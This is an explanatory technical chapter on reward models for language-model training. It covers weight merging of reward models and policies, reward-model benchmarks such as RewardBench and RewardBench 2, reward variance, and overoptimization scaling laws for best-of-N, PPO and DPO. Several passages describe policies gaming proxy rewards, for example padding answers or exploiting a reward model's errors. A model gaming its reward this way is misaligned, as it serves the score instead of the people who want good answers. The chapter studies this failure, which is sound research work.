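Preference pairs for a specialised subject are expensive, but many language models fine-tuned on mathematics or code are available for free. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merge such a model into a general reward model without any further training. Both must come from the same pre-trained model, in this case the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each weight in the main layers,

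θ_merged = 0.35 × θ_maths + 0.65 × θ_reward.

If the mathematics model's share of the average is 0.35, a weight that is 0.10 in that model and 0.20 in the reward model becomes 0.165. The output layer can't be merged this way because the mathematics model's output layer predicts tokens rather than scores, so Lin and colleagues keep the reward model's output layer unchanged. The merged layers are meant to carry more information about whether a calculation is right, in a form that this output layer can still use. The method stops working if the mathematics model's share is too large, and Lin and colleagues recommend a share between 0.2 and 0.5.

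They tried two mathematics models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and a code model that they fine-tuned themselves. The last column of the table shows how often the reward model picked a correct answer from 16 attempts at a grade-school mathematics problem:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Code | Mathematics | GSM8K, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
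| With MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| With MAmmoTH | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| With the code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | – |
| With MAmmoTH and the code model | – | – | – | 83.0 | 85.2 | 39.5 |

The other columns are accuracies on parts of RewardBench. Merging with MAmmoTH raised mathematics accuracy by 17 points. As an alternative, Lin and colleagues trained the reward model further on a small set of mathematics pairs, which raised accuracy by only half a point.

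Merging in MetaMath improved the code score more than merging in the code model did, so part of the gain probably doesn't come from knowledge of a particular subject. Adding the code model to the mathematics merge, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, didn't improve the code score further. Every merge also made the reward model worse on Chat Hard and slightly worse on safety, where it was already below the 50% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues don't consider these losses significant, but they might matter to a developer who wants one reward model for everything.

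The benchmark gains also overstate how much better the merged model is at picking answers. In a second experiment, which merged reward and mathematics models based on Mistral, the RewardBench mathematics score rose from 55.0 to 85.0, but best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 44.2 to 46.6. One possible reason is that right and wrong answers are formatted differently in some of RewardBench's mathematics pairs. A merged model could learn to recognise the format from mathematics training, but this wouldn't help it choose among 16 answers from the same policy.

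The merged model left best-of-16 accuracy on a set of short Python problems unchanged at 17.2%. The policy seldom produced a correct program in any of its 16 attempts, so better selection could not have helped much.

All the models had about 7 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues didn't use the merged models for reinforcement learning, where a policy might learn to exploit a merged model in ways that testing on a fixed set of pairs doesn't reveal.

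Meta could in principle have done something similar with Llama 3's code expert. It is not known whether the expert, after its extra trillion tokens of training, would still be linearly connected to the reward model.

### Adding images to a text reward model

In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to extend a text-only reward model to images by merging it with Llama 3.2 Vision. The language parts of both models are derived from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The merged model keeps the vision model's image-processing parts and the reward model's output layer, and the layers in between combine weights from both.

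Plain averaging has a drawback here, because it dilutes what each model has learned. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.2 in the vision model and left it alone in the reward model, an equal average keeps only half of the change. The alternative is to add up the changes themselves. *ACLArena* (2026) gives the general formula as

θ_merged = θ_0 + λ_1(θ_1 − θ_0) + λ_2(θ_2 − θ_0) + …,

where θ_0 is the common starting point and each difference is called a task vector. If the λs add up to 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. If both are 1, the merged model keeps the whole 0.2. A variant called DARE first drops a large share of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest, so that the two sets of changes collide less often.

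VL-RewardBench asks which of two answers about an image is better. In the other two tests, the reward model chose the best of eight answers to questions that involve images:

| | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| Vision model as judge | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| Text reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
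| Merged with task vectors | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| Merged with task vectors and DARE | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 |

Before merging, both models did worse than random choice on VL-RewardBench. The best merged model scored 59.7%, which is clearly better than either but still low for a choice between two answers. It used the images, since its score fell to 44.5% without them.

Merging helped much less on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder reasoning questions. Plain averaging did worse than random choice. The DARE version scored 30.3 with the images and 32.1 without them, so the images seem to have lowered its score. Li and colleagues suggest that judging these answers depends more on whether the text is coherent.

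The best settings also differed between tests. Li and colleagues chose theirs using 400 examples from another dataset, and they stress that this choice matters. Like the DogeRM team, they did no reinforcement learning.

### Averaging policies

Policies can also be combined after training, which offers another way to deal with conflicting rewards. If developers put two rewards into a weighted sum, they have to choose the weights before training and start again if they don't like the result. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the policies:

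θ = λθ_1 + (1 − λ)θ_2.

Changing λ changes the balance between the two rewards without further training. A developer using weighted sums of the rewards would need 66 training runs to try every mixture of three rewards in steps of 10%. Rewarded soups need three runs, after which the developer only has to average the weights and test the resulting model for each mixture.

One study tested weight averaging on LLaMA-7B policies trained with PPO. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and another on factual accuracy. Averaging the policies gave a range of trade-offs about as good as training separate policies on different weighted sums of the two rewards. The study also averaged four policies trained on four reward models for a chat assistant.

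The researchers' proof that the averages are close to the best possible compromises covers only a simplified case, which is reasonable when the policies haven't moved far apart. They also measured success with the same reward models that the policies had trained on, so an average of two policies that each exploit their own reward model might score well without writing better answers.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use averaging to limit how much a policy forgets while it pursues a single reward. Each round has three steps:

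1. **A moving reference.** Several policies train separately with reinforcement learning. The KL penalty compares each policy with a running average of its own weights, instead of with the fixed SFT model. At every training step, this average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy, so the penalty starts out strict and gradually loosens.
2. **A merge of the policies.** The method combines their task vectors by spherical interpolation, which preserves their length. If two task vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, their ordinary average has a length of only 0.71, so it would lose almost a third of the movement away from the starting point.
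3. **A step back.** The method moves the merged policy part of the way back towards the weights from which the round began. This gives up some reward in exchange for a lower KL divergence, and recovers some of what the model knew from pre-training.

The result becomes the starting point for the next round. In experiments with Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma, repeating the procedure produced policies with higher reward at the same KL divergence. Running the finished policy takes no extra compute, but training it takes several reinforcement learning runs per round. Llama 3's developers had already rejected PPO partly because of the compute it required, and would have found these runs hard to justify for a model with 405 billion parameters.

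The same idea works with DPO. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges policies from repeated rounds of DPO, on the grounds that continuously optimising a single model can make it too specialised. Averaging in an earlier version might also have helped Llama 2 keep its skill at rhyming.

Merging can also destroy capabilities. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that models often interfere with each other when combined carelessly. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) measures the damage by counting the test questions that a specialised model answers correctly and a merged model gets wrong. It then merges the models again, giving more weight to the tasks with the largest losses. This method requires test questions for every capability.

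## Testing a reward model across capabilities

A merge or a new data mix can make a reward model less accurate on one capability without anyone noticing, so developers test reward models before using them. They collect prompts with responses they already know to be better or worse, and count how often the reward model scores the better response higher. The test takes minutes, while training a policy can take days. However, it is unclear how well the result predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

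### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, so guessing gets 50%. For best-of-N accuracy, the reward model scores one good response and several worse ones to the same prompt, and succeeds only if the good one gets the highest score. With four responses, guessing gets 25%.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to a coding question:

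| | Working program | Broken program 1 | Broken program 2 | Broken program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The reward model scores the working program above two of the three broken ones, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. But rejection sampling would keep the broken program that scored highest. If this happened on every prompt, pairwise accuracy would still be 67%, while best-of-4 accuracy would be zero, which is worse than picking at random. Another reward model could rank the working program first on two-thirds of prompts and last on the rest, and it would score 67% on both tests.

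Best-of-N accuracy also falls as N grows. If a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, the good response outscores three others 73% of the time, but outscores 29 others only about 5% of the time. The actual fall is smaller because real mistakes aren't independent: a good response with a high score tends to outscore all the others. Rejection sampling is also easier than this test when several of the sampled responses are good.

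### RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from existing preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues point out in *RewardBench* (2024) that annotators disagreed so often in these datasets that reward models could not score much above 60 to 70% accuracy. Their benchmark uses pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

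Most of its Chat pairs contain one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. In many Chat Hard pairs, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different request. The Safety pairs test whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words. The Reasoning pairs, mostly about code, each contain a correct answer and a faulty one.

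The overall score is an average over categories, so it can hide a weak one. One reward model based on Mistral scored 76.9% overall and 97.8% on Chat, but only 50.7% on Chat Hard. It could distinguish a good answer from a poor one, but its accuracy was close to chance when a fluent answer did not address the prompt.

RewardBench became the standard test, and its scores then became less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE test, reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. One possible reason is that developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark.

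### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced the pairs with a best-of-4 test. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. The test has six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | How the team identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
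| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as not using the letter "u" | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Majority vote among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request, at least in part | Written criteria and a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | The wrong responses answer altered versions of the prompt |
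| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | The team wrote the examples with help from AI models |

Ties works differently from the other domains. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", so a good reward model should score every valid answer above every wrong one. The gap between valid and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring valid answers. Otherwise, training could push the policy towards one valid colour over another about as strongly as it pushes the policy towards being right.

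Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, since the correct response has to outscore three wrong ones instead of one. The best model in the published table, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instruction following.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which show how much an average can conceal. These three all start from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, and differ in their training pairs:

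| Training pairs | Factuality | Instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 74.3 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Skywork | 62.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |

The first two averages differ by only 3.2 points, but the model trained on the Tülu data judged facts much better, and the one trained on the Skywork data judged relevance much better. Training on both datasets kept most of each strength, which supports using one reward model for several capabilities. However, the combined model had the best average but was the worst of the three at mathematics.

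Small differences within a domain may be noise. Instruction following has only 160 prompts, so a score of 42% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The average gives all six domains equal weight, so these 160 prompts count as much as the 495 for Focus.

The choice of domains can also change how models rank. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain because it doesn't fit the paper's method, and uses 100 prompts from each of the other domains for development. In the original table, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model averages 76.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75.4%. Without Ties, Claude would lead with 77.0% to the Llama model's 73.6%.

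RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for code, tool use or languages other than English, so its average score would be weak evidence of how well a reward model handles several of the capabilities that Llama 3's reward model covered. Each Safety prompt comes with one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that favours refusals too much would apparently lose no points on those prompts. The original RewardBench tested for this fault.

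### Predicting best-of-N and PPO results

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-16 sampling. The Tülu 3 SFT model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven ordinary benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark results of the responses they picked. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted results on both mathematics and code.

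The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger chat models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice among those responses mattered less, and the benchmark results became less informative. A high correlation across 113 models of very different quality doesn't mean the test can separate the best few.

The relationship was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks. The SFT model scored 54.1 before further training and 60.3 after DPO on the Tülu 3 preference pairs.

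| Reward models used | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tülu 3 family, whose training data included the Tülu 3 pairs | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained only on Skywork pairs | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

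The benchmark identified the bad reward models but couldn't rank those that scored above about 50. In the first row, the reward model that led to the best policy scored only 55.6.

The reward models in the last row, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses, but surprisingly, PPO with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that for PPO, the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

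Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pre-trained Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so sharing a pre-trained checkpoint was not enough to prevent the mismatch here. The reward model didn't have to start from exactly the same model as the policy, because two of the nine successful reward models started from the final Tülu 3 model after reinforcement learning. Repeated runs with a weaker KL penalty showed the same gap. But the comparison covers only one policy and one alternative starting model, and the researchers don't establish what causes the mismatch.

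The reward models did slightly favour responses written by their own base model or its relatives, which is a reason for caution when developers compare responses from several models. This bias matters less for rejection sampling from a single checkpoint, which was the main use of the scores in Llama 3's training. The best-of-16 results suggest that a good reward model from another family can work well for that purpose.

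### When the best response depends on the request

Most benchmarks treat one response as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can change its ranking when the user wants something different. It has 1,097 test cases in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, language models write four responses to the same task that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Another step produces four prompts that are more specific, each making a different response the best one.

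In one case, the task is to define armed robbery. A terse, formal response suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always favours thorough answers would pick the right response for only one of the two prompts.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including language models prompted to act as judges:

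| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |

The best model scored 49.27%, failing to identify the most suitable response about half the time. The Skywork model had scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2, where random guessing would also get 25%.

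The last column shows how often the ranking stayed the same across three wordings of a prompt. The large judges did as well as the Skywork model at finding the best response, but their full rankings were much less stable. Stability alone doesn't show that a model ranks responses well, because a reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked responses by length would be perfectly stable.

The safety domain tests style rather than safety, because its prompts are all harmless and Zhou and Li removed refusals. They also checked that the mathematics and code responses were correct, so the Skywork model's 41.96% on reasoning shows difficulty in matching an explanation to a request. The model may still be good at spotting wrong answers. Language models wrote all the responses and the specific prompts, and Zhou and Li didn't train any policies to see whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

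### When the best response depends on the user

Two people can also send the same prompt and want different answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to individual users' questions on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each user has a list of things the answer should cover. The chosen response covers them, and the rejected one was written to leave them out, although both are otherwise good. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave chosen responses about 4.9 for meeting the user's needs and rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored slightly lower on general helpfulness.

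No reward model passed 76% in any of the three domains. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9%. Larger models weren't reliably better: a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three domains.

In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so they could do better than chance only because personal wishes partly overlap with what most people like. Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. When the input included the user's actual list of wishes, accuracy was almost perfect. The difficulty is therefore mostly in working out what someone wants, and much less in judging a response once that is known.

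Ma and colleagues say their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, but their evidence is weak. They compared the benchmark's ranking of six reward models with the rankings after best-of-16 and PPO. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. These were higher than for two earlier personalised tests, but with six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The policy was also small, with 0.5 billion parameters.

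### Accurate scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward model's accuracy alone can't predict the results of reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them.

Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the responses that the policy would write to a given prompt. It is the variance of those scores, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. If nearly all the policy's responses get the same score, the scores give training little basis for making any of them more probable.

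Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, A to D:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Accurate model | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 6 of 6 | 0.0005 |
| Less accurate model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 of 6 | 0.075 |

Reinforcement learning favours responses that score above the average, so if the policy can adjust each response separately, the gold reward at first rises in proportion to the sum of

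(gold reward − average gold reward) × (score − average score)

over the four responses. This sum is 0.032 for the accurate model and 0.26 for the less accurate one, so the policy improves about eight times as fast with the worse ranking. Best-of-4 would pick A with either model. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

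Their first theorem covers ordinary language models. It shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small, and that the gradient can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too.

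Two further theorems use a simpler policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one, if the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good response. The other shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. If a reward model gives a high score to only one good response, a policy that almost never writes that response gets nearly equal scores for its other responses.

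Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix low variance in the example above, because the calculation uses exact averages. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern.

### The experiment on reward variance

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with different reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. For a fair comparison, they put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows some of the models:

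| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

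The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than training with the gold scores. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained models than under the gold scores, and could start to fall.

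After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be perfectly accurate and slow.

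A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied by policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its scores the most. But it was too inaccurate to produce the highest gold reward, so developers need a reward model with both accuracy and high variance.

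A reward model that covers several capabilities could have adequate reward variance on chat prompts and very low reward variance on code. PPO would then improve chat while coding hardly changed, even if the reward model ranked programs perfectly. This is a prediction from the theory, since neither experiment separated capabilities.

### Using a benchmark before training a policy

RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so it is a quick way to reject bad candidates. For rejection sampling, a clearly higher score in the relevant domain is a good reason to choose one reward model over another. For PPO, the same difference may not predict which reward model will train the better policy, and the score may be misleading if the reward model and the policy were built on different base models.

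The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was much less accurate on the policy's responses, so a developer who tested it only on UltraFeedback pairs would have overestimated its accuracy. This suggests that it is more useful to sample several responses per prompt from the policy itself, identify the best ones, and measure accuracy and variance separately for each capability. Programs can label the responses for mathematics and much of code, but chat would need people or a trusted judge.

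Even this check describes only the policy at the start of training, before PPO changes its responses.

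## How quality falls when the score is pushed too far

As developers optimise a policy against a reward model, the score normally keeps rising. Response quality also rises at first, then levels off and eventually falls. Researchers have measured this curve for best-of-N, PPO and DPO, and found formulas that describe its shape.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

A reward model's score reflects both the quality of the response and the model's error, so the response with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

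Suppose quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 30 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.9 above average. Only half of this, about 1.4, is quality, and the rest is error. A perfect reward model would have picked a response whose quality was about 2.0 above average. In general, the share of the extra score that is real is

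variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI prove this formula for normally distributed errors. They point out that such errors make the scores too high but can't make quality fall. For example, if half of every gain in score is real, a higher score still means a better response on average.

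They think quality falls mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to give them higher scores, and will then keep doing so long after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

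A feature can also correlate with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but a policy that pads its answers doesn't make them more informative.

According to Lambert, the underlying errors may come from a reward model that can't represent people's preferences, one that has overfitted its training data, or mistakes in training the policy. He considers it an open question which of these cause the failures that developers see.

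### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

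*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the reward model to imitate the real situation, in which people's preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully.

The team then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N or PPO, and recorded both rewards. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-N chose these answers:

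| N | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer had the highest proxy score at N = 10, but at N = 30 the proxy scored a worse answer higher. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, as in the last row, where it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

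### The two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured from the initial policy's average, follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- d(α − β log d) for PPO.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO or the KL penalty.

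For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α / 2β,

where the gold reward is α² / 4β. At twice that d, the gold reward is back to zero, so the responses are no better than the initial policy's.

For PPO, the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1).

At its peak, the gold reward is β times d. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, where the gold reward is 1.79. The gold reward then falls slowly, to 1.66 at 40 nats.

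Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data better than alternatives, and didn't derive them from theory. The PPO formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. But the best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

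The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N follows from a short argument. Take one possible response, and let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below it. The chance that it beats N − 1 other samples is u^(N − 1), and it could be any of the N samples, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. Since log u averages −1/N for the winners, the result is

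KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This assumes that no two samples are the same, which is why the formula can overstate the divergence.

Llama 3 used 10 to 30 samples per prompt in a round, which gives 1.4 to 2.4 nats. Whether this is safe depends on the reward model. The table uses the best-of-N formula with α = 1 and two invented values of β:

| N | KL (nats) | Gold reward if β = 0.2 | Gold reward if β = 0.4 |
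|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With β = 0.2, the peak is at N ≈ 1,400, and 30 samples already give 86% of the possible gain. With β = 0.4, the peak is at N ≈ 12, so 30 samples are slightly worse than 10.

The divergence can also build up over several rounds. Suppose a policy learned to imitate the winning responses perfectly, and the developers then sampled from it again and picked winners with the same reward model. Two rounds of best-of-30 would be equivalent to one round of best-of-900, and six rounds to best-of-729 million. Six rounds would therefore produce a divergence of about 19 nats, far past the peak in both columns of the table. Llama 3's developers limited this by retraining the reward model in every round, and the policy also learned from a lot of data that the reward model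 hadn't selected. Even so, a divergence of 2.4 nats in a single round doesn't mean that the whole procedure stayed close to its starting point.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy reward model, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A small fall in β matters because β appears in an exponent. In the PPO example above, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak from 1.79 to 2.24 and moves it from 20 to 41 nats.

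More comparisons also help, although the team found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. It gained less because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team tested only these two sizes.

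PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so a PPO policy at 20 nats is not necessarily more over-optimised than a best-of-N policy at 5 nats. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

With a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward was no higher. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. This is compatible with Meta's finding that the penalty reduced reward hacking in Llama 2, because stopping early prevents the later decline in quality. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

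They also use the PPO formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Taken literally, this means six rounds could achieve six times the best gain from one round, since each new reward model would let the policy repeat that gain in full. That is hard to believe, because a better policy has less left to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. The direction of the effect is plausible, but they did not test it.

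All these results measure disagreement between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data. People's labels can also differ from what people want, and the experiment leaves this out. If annotators reward confident mistakes, for instance, both the proxy and the gold model will too, and the gold reward will keep rising while the responses get worse.

### The same curve under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so it isn't obvious that it can over-optimise one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven values of DPO's β. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries better than those in the dataset.

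The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The same happened with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use the same pairs with different loss functions. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to this decline.

When β was small, which let the policy move a long way, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data and then declined. A developer who tested checkpoints along the way would have kept a better model than one who always finished the pass.

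The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that the win rate peaks, but not that DPO follows PPO's curve.

DPO can fail this way because its preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what the policy could write. As in the earlier toy example with three responses, the loss can be at its minimum even when the policy mostly writes responses that are in none of the pairs.

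Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences in an artificial task. With all three methods, the network came to assign substantial probability to sequences it had never seen.

The usual training measurements don't reveal the decline, so developers have to judge the responses themselves. The researchers calculated how often the policy's implicit reward, which is β times the change in log-probability, ranked held-out pairs correctly. Among models of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the loss had a clear relationship with the win rate. As the probability of the chosen responses fell, the win rate first improved and only later got worse, so this probability isn't a simple warning sign either.

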